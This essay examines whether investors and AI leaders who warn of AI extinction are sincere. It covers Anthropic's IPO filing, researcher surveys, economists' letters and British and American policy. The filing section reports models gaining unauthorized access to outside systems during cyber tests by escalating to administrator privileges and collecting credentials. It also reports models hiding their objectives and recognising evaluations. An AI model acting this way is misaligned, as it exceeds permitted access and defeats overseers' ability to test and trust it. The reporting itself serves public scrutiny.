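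| Shutting out rivals | Own part of a leading company, and ask for rules that it can afford but smaller companies can't |
| Insurance | Hold a modest amount of AI shares, spread over several companies; worry mostly about jobs and savings |

Owning AI shares while calling for regulation fits all four, although critics cite it more than anything else. So does signing an open letter.

Several people gave these warnings before they had anything to advertise. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, called AI the "number one risk for this century" in 2011, when the company was a year old and had no product. Musk tweeted in 2017 that AI was "vastly more risk than North Korea" (Fortune, 2023), six years before he owned xAI. He had already co-founded OpenAI by then, but as a non-profit. The private emails from 2015 and 2016 are even better evidence, because the senders had no reason to advertise to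 their own co-founders. Together, these statements are strong evidence that these men were afraid of AI, though they may still exaggerate that fear today when it suits them.

People who sincerely believe AI is dangerous may still build it. Sean Goedecke, a blogger who has followed this world for his whole adult life, describes the insiders' reasoning that researchers who think they can build an aligned AI should work day and night, because somebody else may build a hostile one first. The same fear can therefore lead people both to warn about AI and to invest in it. This reasoning is also very convenient for anybody who wants to get rich from AI, and outsiders will find it hard to tell who sincerely believes it.

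In 2023, computer scientist Timnit Gebru's research institute called the talk of God-like AI "hype" that companies use to attract attention and capital. The argument that these warnings are advertising rests partly on their timing. Anthropic's staff and chief executive were warning the public in September 2026, while the company was preparing to sell its shares. One investor said in Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (2026) that this kind of attention is "what you want when you are doing an IPO roadshow".

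But others whom Axios interviewed doubted that such warnings help sell shares. The investor Paul Kedrosky said that opinions were "all over the map", and that some feared the doom talk would prompt the White House to take a stake in the company and dilute everyone else's shares. Mark Malek, chief investment officer at Siebert, was far less worried about the end of humanity than about AI failures that would cost companies money. Investors like him won't pay more for a company's shares because its product might be deadly. A warning also advertises the whole industry, so it is an inefficient way to sell one company's shares.

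An investor can own AI shares as insurance and sincerely hope that they do badly. Suppose she has $1 million in ordinary companies and fears that AI will destroy 70% of their value while AI shares rise tenfold. She moves $72,000 into AI shares. If her fear comes true, the remaining $928,000 shrinks to about $278,000, but the AI shares grow to $720,000, leaving her with about $1 million. If AI flops and those shares become worthless, she loses about 7%.

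Insurance could explain why Jones holds baskets of shares, or why Jensen has some of the holdings, alongside warnings about unemployment. It can't explain holding shares as protection against extinction, because the investor wouldn't survive to collect the money. It also doesn't fit Aschenbrenner, who has bet so heavily on AI that he would need insurance against being wrong. Tallinn's investments are a kind of insurance for other people, because he intends to spend the proceeds on reducing the danger.

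### Baptists and bootleggers

The best-known case against people who warn about AI is *Why AI Will Save the World*, a June 2023 essay by Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. He borrowed an idea from the economist Bruce Yandle about Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s. Baptists supported such laws because they thought drinking was wicked, and bootleggers because the laws removed their legal competition.

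Andreessen thought AI had both Baptists and bootleggers. The Baptists sincerely believe that AI could destroy society. The bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if governments licensed a few AI companies and shielded them from start-ups and free, open-source models. He suspected that some apparent Baptists were really bootleggers, because universities and campaign groups paid them to be alarmed. He thought the bootleggers usually win, and cited the American banking reforms after the 2008 financial crisis. The public wanted the reforms to deal with banks that were "too big to fail", but those banks ended up much larger.

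The banking example is a fair warning about Jensen's proposals. Bridgewater's *Greg Jensen* page lists his repeated public calls for AI regulation between August and October 2026, including guest essays for *The New York Times* and *The Economist*. In September he proposed regulating the largest owners of AI computing power like systemically important banks, which face stricter supervision than small ones. Such rules would fall mainly on companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which he has funded, so he does not look like a bootlegger. Andreessen could answer that big banks had little to fear from such rules either. Whether Andreessen would be right depends on details such as who pays for the inspections and how high the threshold is.

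Hogarth's plan fits the theory badly. It would have merged the leading companies and outlawed their competitors, as a bootlegger might wish, but it would also have stopped the merged company from selling God-like AI until somebody could prove it safe. Until then, its owners would have gained little from having no competitors.

Andreessen had a financial interest too. Three months before the essay, his firm led a $150 million investment in Character.AI, a chatbot start-up. The firm makes much of its money from young companies that strict rules could hold back. By his own test, readers should be suspicious of him. But besides questioning motives, he argued that fear of AI deciding to kill people is a category error, because AI is not alive and wants nothing. His financial interest does not affect whether that argument is correct.

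David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, made a similar charge against Anthropic in October 2025. Jack Clark, one of its co-founders, had published an essay about his fear of the systems he was helping to build. Sacks replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that an industry gains control of the officials who are supposed to oversee it. Sacks also blamed Anthropic for a rush of state laws that he said were hurting start-ups.

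Dario Amodei answered a week later. Anthropic had supported California's SB 53, which requires large AI developers to publish their safety plans but exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million from its main duties. Amodei added that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so it would gain nothing by harming them. He also said the company had given up significant revenue by refusing to sell to firms under Chinese control.

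The exemption is a good answer to the charge about start-ups, but a weaker one to the charge about large rivals. Anthropic already published much of what the law requires, so complying was easier for it than for a competitor that had published nothing, though a company can benefit from a rule and still sincerely think it is right.

Later events suggest that Anthropic has had little success at regulatory capture, though they don't show that it never tried. In February 2026 Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to let the government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, describes the dispute and Anthropic's warning that it could damage the company's reputation and drive customers away.

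### What each warning cost

Economists trust a statement more when a liar would lose a lot by making it. Suppose half of the people who might warn about AI are sincere. If a speaker risks nothing by warning, sincere and insincere people will both do it, and the chance that any given speaker is sincere stays at half. If warning means losing a job or a fortune, perhaps 40% of the sincere people will still do it but only 5% of the others. Eight out of nine of those who warn would then be sincere.

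Hogarth does fairly well by this standard. Anthropic was reportedly worth about $4 billion in spring 2023, and it was worth about $1.75 trillion on its first day of trading. Even if later share issues had halved his stake, every $1,000 of stock he sold would have become more than $200,000. But he sold because his new post required it, and in 2023 he got a fair price for shares that might never have risen in value. The essay may also have helped him get the post. His promise to stop funding the race is better evidence, because he made it before anyone offered him anything and it ruled out the most profitable investments of the decade.

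Tallinn has made money, at least on paper, by funding companies that build the technology he fears. However, he has publicly doubted whether those companies should be doing this work at all, and he has given tens of millions of dollars to safety and related causes through one grant program alone. The donations are convincing evidence of his sincerity because he can't get the money back.

Musk gave up almost nothing by signing the letter, which called for a pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4. His own company, X.AI, was a few weeks old, so a pause would have held up OpenAI, his main rival, while he bought chips and hired staff. His tweets from 2017 are therefore much better evidence of his beliefs than the letter is.

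Jones also risked very little by giving his warning. The watermarks he wants would hardly affect a basket of AI shares, and he could sell the basket in a day. But he had little to gain either, because a fund manager's warning that AI might kill half of humanity is unlikely to persuade people to buy Nvidia shares, and a stake of 0.4% gave him little reason to try.

Jensen is harder to judge. The rules he wants could reduce the value of his stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, and clients may dislike hearing their manager talk about extinction. But in July 2026 he told clients to expect tighter regulation, slower revenue growth and a shortage of capital in AI. If Bridgewater had positioned itself for that, his campaign would help its trades. Michael Burry's hope for a crash raises the same problem, because he is known for betting against markets and may have money on the result. Neither man has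 published enough about his positions for outsiders to check.

Aschenbrenner would lose a lot of money on his large bet if his forecast were wrong, so his holdings are good evidence that he expects AI to become extremely powerful and profitable. They aren't evidence that he thinks it is dangerous, because if superintelligence went badly, he would lose no more by owning Anthropic than by owning anything else.

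Anthropic also lost business by refusing the Pentagon's terms, which showed that it will do so for some principles. But those principles concerned surveillance and weapons, so the refusal doesn't prove how much the company would give up to prevent a takeover by AI. Its conduct on that risk looks weaker. Safety projects got only about 6% of its research computing during one sample week in July 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026). Amodei called for slower progress that September, but the company had so far lost nothing by the call, and it released a new version of its Opus model ten days later.

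### What Anthropic told buyers of its shares

A company that sells shares to the American public must first file a prospectus, known as an S-1. Buyers can sue if it misstates or leaves out something important, and they don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. An interview carries much less legal risk, so the prospectus Anthropic filed on October 26, 2026, is a useful check on what its leaders say elsewhere.

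*Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the risk section of Anthropic's prospectus runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. Length is a poor measure of frankness, because prospectuses are repetitive. Lawyers also have every reason to list each conceivable disaster, because investors can sue over a danger the company left out but have little ground to sue over one that never happens. A statement in a prospectus that something "could" happen is therefore weak evidence that the company expects it.

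Statements about what has already happened are much stronger evidence than warnings about the future. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. One of them found a password, used it to get administrator access, collected more credentials, changed settings and read someone's personal information. According to Mills, the company said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks or trying to escape oversight. Anthropic would have been in serious legal trouble if it had made up either the incidents or that finding.

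Anthropic also told buyers that its models' awareness of being tested is "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". It said that the models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that they now do a growing share of its research, including safety research. It warned that its models' abilities might grow faster than its safety measures, and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. Advertising does not explain these admissions well, because they give regulators and future plaintiffs something to quote and do nothing to make Claude sound like a better product.

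Anthropic was more guarded about extinction. It wrote that "concerns have been raised", inside and outside the company, that advanced AI without proper safeguards could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". In that passage, quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), the company gave no probability and didn't say whether it shared the concerns. Amodei has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10% to 25%, according to Nolan.

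Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that Anthropic was playing down the danger a good deal, because it wanted a grand mission but also wanted to sound as much like a normal business as possible. A wish to reassure buyers explains the mild wording better than fear of lawsuits does, since overstating the risk would have been legally safe. This weakens the cynical reply that Amodei's estimate is just talk and that Anthropic became modest once it could be sued. If talk of doom sold shares, the document written to sell them would have been the obvious place for his estimate.

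The filing's form also limits what readers can learn from it. The State of AI, a commentary site, pointed out before Anthropic filed that securities law assumes the worst outcome is financial, so a warning about human extinction is either the most important risk factor ever filed or a category error. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complained that the filing covers very little of what could happen to everyone else, and proposed a second prospectus for the public. A public prospectus that carried the same liability would be a much better test of what the company believes.

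### When the motive matters

Whether AI is dangerous doesn't depend on the motives of the people who warn about it, just as alcohol damages the liver whether or not bootleggers profit from banning it. Tallinn's donations and Hogarth's promise show that the two men believe what they say, but not that they are right, since people have given up far more for beliefs that turned out to be false.

A speaker's motive matters when listeners have to take a claim on trust. Only Hogarth can report what AI leaders told him in private, and only the guests at Jones's conference know what the four developers meant by 10%. Amodei's estimate of 10% to 25% comes with no calculation that anyone could repeat. Readers should discount such claims according to what the speaker might gain, including claims by Andreessen or Sacks that the danger is imaginary.

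Other claims need much less trust. METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face independently, and anyone can check the figures for training compute or read the argument that a system with almost any goal will want resources. A reader who suspects Jensen of promoting his trades can ignore his opinion but still has to address this evidence and the argument about resources.

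## How have AI researchers and economists judged the warnings?

AI researchers disagree about the danger at least as much as investors do. Their best-known dispute began in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, which Jaan Tallinn co-founded, published an open letter. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not pause quickly.

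Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal signed the letter. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, refused, and joked on Twitter that it was 1440 and the Catholic Church wanted a six-month moratorium on the printing press. Bengio, LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton had shared the Turing Award, the highest honor in computing, four years earlier for their work on the neural networks behind modern AI. Hinton did not sign either, because he still worked at Google and did not want to criticize it before he left.

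Timnit Gebru and three other critics of large language models replied to the letter through her research institute. They thought it distracted from harm that companies were already causing by exploiting workers, taking people's data and concentrating power. They wanted a law to make it clear when people were looking at machine-generated content. Paul Tudor Jones later proposed a very similar law as his first step.

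### Where they stand now

Bengio went further than the letter in October 2025, when he compared building machines that are much smarter than people and want to preserve themselves to "creating a competitor to humanity", according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*. He expected major risks in five to ten years, possibly sooner, and said even a 1% chance of extinction was unacceptable. He had started a nonprofit, LawZero, with $30 million to build an AI that does not act on its own and can check systems that do.

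In September 2026, Hinton backed Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown. He told ABC Radio in Australia that most experts now expect AI to exceed human intelligence within a decade, and that it would be foolish to build such systems before anyone knows how to control them. But he regards experts' figures for the risk as guesses, and he put the honest range at well above 1% and well below 99%, as Wood (2026) reported in *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence*.

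If Hinton is right, Jones's 10%, Amodei's 10% to 25% and estimates close to zero are all guesses rather than measurements. Hinton's range is also a guess, but it is enough to support his advice, because few people would board a plane knowing only that the chance of a crash was well above 1%.

Others have become more alarmed. Paul Christiano, a computer scientist known for his work on alignment, now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", Chivers (2026) reported that same month in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*.

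LeCun remains unconvinced by the warnings. In November 2025, after Anthropic described a cyberattack that AI had largely carried out, he accused people of using dubious studies to scare the public so that regulators would wipe out open-source models. This is Marc Andreessen's argument about bootleggers. LeCun also had something to gain, because he was leaving Meta to start a company based on his belief that language models will never reach human intelligence but systems that learn how the physical world works might.

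Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist who studies AI policy, is closer to Gebru's position. In *AI will not "launch" again (Intelligence Explosion II)* (Bryson, 2026), she predicted that no runaway AI would appear within six months and argued that "AI" was the wrong name for the world's problems. She was more worried about elections, war, climate change and inequality so extreme that governments struggle to regulate companies. Her six-month prediction may well come true, but that would be little evidence about what happens by 2028 or 2035, which are closer to the dates most of the worried investors have in mind.

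### Does talk of extinction draw attention away from present harm?

*Nature* sided with Gebru in a June 2023 editorial that told people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday while AI posed risks today. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on how to judge such risks in public, disputes the editorial. It argues that the bar for taking a danger seriously should be lower when the potential harm is greater, which is close to Bengio's point about a 1% chance. This is a good reason to study a risk, but it does not show that doing so would leave enough attention for other risks.

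Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about existential risk makes people less concerned about the harm AI does now. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and the rest in Britain. One group read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about AI's current harms, such as bias and misinformation, and a third about its benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the texts would differ in topic but not in writing quality.

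Afterward, participants rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter. The headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third.

Concern about present harms did not reliably fall. The only drop was in the second experiment, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correcting for the number of hypotheses, a difference that large would occur by chance about 5% of the time. There was no such drop in the third experiment, which had 4,800 participants. Every group in that experiment thought AI was more likely to cause today's harms than an existential disaster.

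They also rated the two kinds of harm as about equally serious if they happened. People very likely consider extinction worse than misinformation, so a ten-point scale may be too coarse for the comparison. This matters less for the main result, which compares groups that used the same scale.

These experiments are good evidence that readers can worry about both dangers at once. But critics like Gebru are also concerned with what legislators, funders and journalists, who have limited time and money, do over several years. Bryson was angry partly about Britain spending £100 million a year on its AI Security Institute, whose staff she regards as lobbyists for the industry. A survey taken minutes after people read some headlines cannot show whether that money would have done more good elsewhere.

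### What surveys of researchers have found

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers about the future of their field four times since 2016, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The best-known round was in October 2023. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) received answers from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. They had written to about 20,000, so roughly one in seven replied. They asked about extinction in three ways and put only one version to each person:

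| What could cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The median is the middle answer, and a minority who are very worried pull up the mean. If five people answered 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 65%, their median would be 5% and their mean 16.2%, as in the first row. Depending on the question's wording, 38% to 51% of the researchers gave a chance of 10% or more.

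The differences between the rows support Hinton's remark about guessing. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than AI causing extinction in any way. Yet the researchers asked about loss of control gave a higher median, probably because mentioning a cause made the disaster easier to picture. Adding a 100-year limit should have lowered the answers, but the median stayed the same. The answers suggest that many researchers take the danger seriously, but they depend too much on the wording to be used to tell a 5% risk from a 10% one.

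Critics also objected to the survey's approach. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the field's main scientific society, complained that it framed its questions from the viewpoint of people who already fear existential risk, Scientific American reported in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Worried researchers may also have been more willing to reply. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues checked for this bias in the journal version, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, and found that most groups had responded at similar rates. That is reassuring about the groups they could identify, but nobody knows how worried those who didn't reply were.

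Self-selection can greatly affect the results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked people at a Harvard event a slightly altered version of the first question. Before the event began, their median answer was between 40% and 60%, about ten times the researchers' figure. At a 2026 meeting of specialists in existential risk, 59 attendees gave a median of 25%. Journalists who quote "experts" on the chance of doom can therefore get very different numbers depending on whom they ask.

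Another survey, by a team at University College London, questioned more than 4,000 AI researchers. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam concluded that the results suggest they are not. This is compatible with the 2023 survey, because a researcher may put the chance of extinction at 5% when asked for a number and still worry mostly about misinformation.

### What newer surveys add

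*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which panelists see a summary of one another's answers and can then change their own. The panel put the chance of a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030 above 10% for 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk. It considered weapons and cyberattacks, dangerous abilities in AI systems, concentrated power and false information among the most important. For several risks, the panel thought the chance would stay at 10% or more even with practical precautions.

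The panel used a much lower threshold than Jones did, which is partly why its forecast sounds far worse. It defined a catastrophe as something like a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Jones's disaster would kill about 4,100 times as many people. A single bad hurricane can cause $100 billion in losses, so an expert could agree with the panel on all 18 risks and still expect very few deaths.

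The panel also held AI developers and governments mainly responsible for dealing with the risks, while the harm would fall broadly on users and the public. Economists have a standard argument for regulation in such cases, because a company has too little incentive to prevent harm to other people.

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Researchers at universities were more skeptical about explosive growth than those at frontier developers. Company researchers see unreleased models first, which should make their views better informed. But people who expect explosive growth are also more likely to apply for jobs at those companies, and some employees own company shares.

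In July, 1,171 employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning of a real risk that AI could soon improve faster than people can understand or control it. The signatories, who included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing progress if necessary, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI, a position that the signatories of an open letter had taken in 2023.

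A researcher can support a slowdown without thinking a disaster is likely. Charles Jones calculates that a risk of half a percent a year could be enough to justify slowing down if the benefits of going faster are modest.

### How the surveys compare with Jones's 10%

The four developers Jones heard from gave a 10% chance that AI would kill half of humanity within 20 years. In the 2023 survey, the median researcher gave a 5% chance of something worse within 100 years. If that 5% were spread evenly over the century, one percentage point would fall in the first 20 years, a tenth of the developers' figure. But few people who expect superintelligence soon would spread the risk evenly, and someone who thinks the danger will come mostly in the 2030s could accept both numbers after a small adjustment. The disaster Jones described is also less severe, and it includes an engineered virus, which many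 researchers may not have had in mind when a survey asked them about extinction.

Jones's figure is therefore high, but well within the range of opinion among researchers. About one in six guests at his conference agreed with it, and well over a third of the surveyed researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an even worse outcome. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at DeepMind, puts the chance that AI leads to human extinction at 10% or more and calls that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

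### What economists signed in July 2026

Economists have mostly argued about jobs and growth instead of extinction. On July 13, 2026, four economics professors, Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham, published a short open letter with more than 200 other signatories. More than half of the other signatories were also economists, and more than a dozen had won a Nobel Prize, according to *Prominent economists, tech executives call for new regulatory approach to AI* (Deutscher, 2026).

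They wrote that AI could become "radically more powerful over the next 10 years" and change the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. They mainly feared that many people would lose their jobs, but also thought living standards could rise a great deal. They asked policymakers to build "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" to steer AI toward benefiting humanity, with advice from economists and technologists.

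The request is so broad that hardly anybody could object to it, which helps explain why both Nobel laureates and nearly two dozen employees of Anthropic and OpenAI signed the letter. Vinod Khosla, whose venture capital firm invested $50 million in OpenAI in 2019, also signed. He risked almost nothing by doing so, because the letter names no rule that would reduce the value of his stake. Hinton and other researchers took a much clearer position in October 2025, when they signed a Future of Life Institute letter that urged developers to suspend their attempts to build AGI.

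The economists' letter is better evidence of how economists view AI than of what AI will do. Even the payroll study that Brynjolfsson co-wrote found a clear fall in employment only among young workers. He and his colleagues were therefore warning about something they expected but had not yet measured. Still, economists are usually wary of claims that this time will be different, so it is notable that so many signed one.

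### Economists who expect much less

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu, who shared that year's Nobel Prize in economics, estimated that AI could affect about 20% of the tasks people do at work. He estimated that companies would find it profitable to use AI for about 23% of those tasks within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. He expected AI to cut the cost of each by an average of 14.4%, which multiplied by 4.6% gives a productivity gain of 0.66% over the decade. He put the total increase in GDP from AI at between 1.1% and 1.6%.

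The multiplication is sound, but the answer depends heavily on numbers from studies of AI tools that are now several years old. If companies used AI for half of all tasks and saved twice as much on each, the same formula would give a gain of 14.4%, nearly 22 times Acemoglu's estimate. The formula also leaves out new things that AI might make possible, such as a new drug, because it only counts savings on work that people already do. Acemoglu's later prediction that AI will displace 10% of jobs within a decade is considerably more pessimistic for workers than his productivity estimate would suggest.

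Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, expects slow effects for a different reason. In early 2025 he guessed that AI would add about half a percentage point a year to growth, however clever it became, because the slowest parts of the economy would hold back the rest. A hospital that gets diagnoses in seconds still has to wait for a bed, a nurse and an insurer's approval. This argument does not depend on how good AI is today, so better models weaken it less than they weaken Acemoglu's.

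Low estimates of AI's benefits make its dangers harder to accept. Under Charles Jones's formula, people should accept the risk that Paul Tudor Jones described only if AI adds more than about 1.6 percentage points a year to growth. Acemoglu's highest figure is about a tenth of that, and Cowen's is less than a third. Someone who believed either economist about growth and the four developers about the risk would have to conclude that AI isn't worth the risk. But people who expect little growth from AI usually doubt that it could become powerful enough to be so dangerous.

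### Who has predicted AI best?

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting world events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

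| What people forecast | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Longest tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | 3 hours of human work (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
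| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue, by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, by the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Todd was more optimistic about both tests than most other forecasters, but his predictions were still far too low. He blames part of his error on thinking about percentages in the wrong way. When AI improves steadily, its score tends to double repeatedly, so a rise from 2% to 4% suggests that 10% will become 20%, not 12%.

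The researchers' least accurate forecast was in mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked more than 1,000 of them when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. Their median answer was about 2054. OpenAI published its agents' solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, about 28 years earlier. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

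The people best placed to judge AI can therefore be badly wrong about how fast it will improve. Their estimates of extinction risk may be no better, and they could be too high or too low. Faster progress should increase the risk, because it leaves less time to solve alignment. But many people would once have expected a machine that could solve a Millennium Problem to be dangerous, and the proof has so far harmed nobody, which suggests the risk could also be lower than estimated.

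Company leaders had the best record even though they had the most to gain from exaggerating, which counts against the idea that their predictions are mainly advertising. However, AI improved faster than its earlier trend during this period, which favored whoever expected the most progress. Todd points out that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would continue. If it had faded, the superforecasters might have been more accurate, and results from one 18-month period can't show who will be right about the next.

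The cautious forecasters did much better on the economy. Most of them expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there hasn't been one. The same person could have been wrong about nearly every test score and right about the job market. This fits Cowen's view that the rest of the economy moves more slowly than the technology, and it suggests that a jump in AI's abilities doesn't necessarily mean mass unemployment is close.

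Todd scored superforecasters, researchers, company leaders and himself, but not investors, who have seldom answered the same precise questions. Investors' own forecasts have a mixed record. Ian Hogarth's forecast of computing power by 2024 was far too high, while the forecasts in Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay have been fairly accurate. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, invested in Anthropic's first funding round and signed the economists' letter. In July 2025 he was one of the few to predict the breakthroughs in mathematics, a forecast that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy". Schmidt was right when most researchers were wrong by decades, but one correct forecast is not enough to show that investors as a group predict AI progress better than the people who build or study it.

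## What have governments done in response?

Many of the researchers and economists who signed those letters wanted governments to act. By December 2026 several had responded, and Britain had hired one of the people who warned it. But few governments had passed laws that would stop a company from building an AI system.

### Hogarth's taskforce

The British government announced its AI taskforce in March 2023, a month before Ian Hogarth's essay appeared, so the essay did not prompt its creation. On April 24, the government gave the taskforce £100 million. At that stage, ministers wanted it to help Britain build and use AI as well as make AI safe. On June 18, a few weeks after Rishi Sunak met the heads of the AI companies in May, the government announced that Hogarth would lead it.

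The essay did not lead to the taskforce, but it probably helped Hogarth get the job, since ministers knew from it what he would want to do there. He then had a large say in how much of the taskforce's work was about safety. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, when Sunak held an international summit on AI risks at Bletchley Park. It later became the AI Security Institute.

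The institute tests models, tells developers about the weaknesses it finds and publishes some of the results. It can't demand a model, block a release or fine anybody. Developers let it in because they agreed at Bletchley Park to allow governments to test new models. In principle they have leverage over the institute, because a developer that disliked its findings could refuse to share its next model. So far that does not seem to have made the testers timid, as they have reported serious gaps in every leading model they examined.

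Even generous access from a developer has limits. In December 2026, the institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A model may behave differently when it suspects a test, so its behavior in these evaluations is a poor guide to its behavior elsewhere. Knowing how the model learned to recognize tests would help, but the companies do not tell the institute how they train their best models.

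### Burnham's compact

On November 30, 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on other countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might soon reach a tipping point at which it improves itself without human direction. The Prime Minister's Office published the proposal as *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Britain will chair the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027, and Burnham hopes to use the position to win support for a "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. He will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

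The G20 is a sensible choice because the United States and China both belong to it. But its members act by consensus, and their leaders usually meet late in the year, which is when Leopold Aschenbrenner expects AI to overtake human AI researchers. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, although a parliamentary committee had asked for a law in September. Parliament could give the institute legal powers without waiting for the United States or China, but until it does, the institute will have to ask developers for permission.

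### The American order of June 2026

President Trump abolished a federal safety review of AI models in January 2025. On June 2, 2026, he signed an executive order that brought back a similar review, with an emphasis on cybersecurity. The order asks developers to give the government access to advanced models for a month before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

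Craig McDonogh, the founder of an advisory firm, gave one explanation for the change, according to PPC Land. He said Trump had planned to sign the stricter version in late May but delayed after people in the industry, including the venture capitalist David Sacks, complained. If McDonogh is right, an investor helped weaken American policy on advanced AI that spring. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all praised the order Trump signed.

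Dario Amodei thought governments were much too slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from the same month, he compared them to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. He wrote that in four years AI models had gone from barely managing a line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

### The resignation and the warnings that followed

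Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, after three years of researching how to train AI models there and at OpenAI. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) gives his reasons. He thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake for civilization. He believed Anthropic's staff had, but were racing anyway on the theory that no rival would be as responsible. Hogarth had described Anthropic in nearly the same terms three years earlier.

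Two people who still worked at Anthropic supported Coxon in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at over 10%, and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, said that researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". He said the companies carry on because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

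In *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, the journalists VandeHei and Allen (2026) thought it reckless to ignore people who see unreleased models, but admitted that outsiders could not validate such vague warnings. Hubinger's 10% estimate has that problem. But he also said there is no plan, and he would know, because making one is part of his job.

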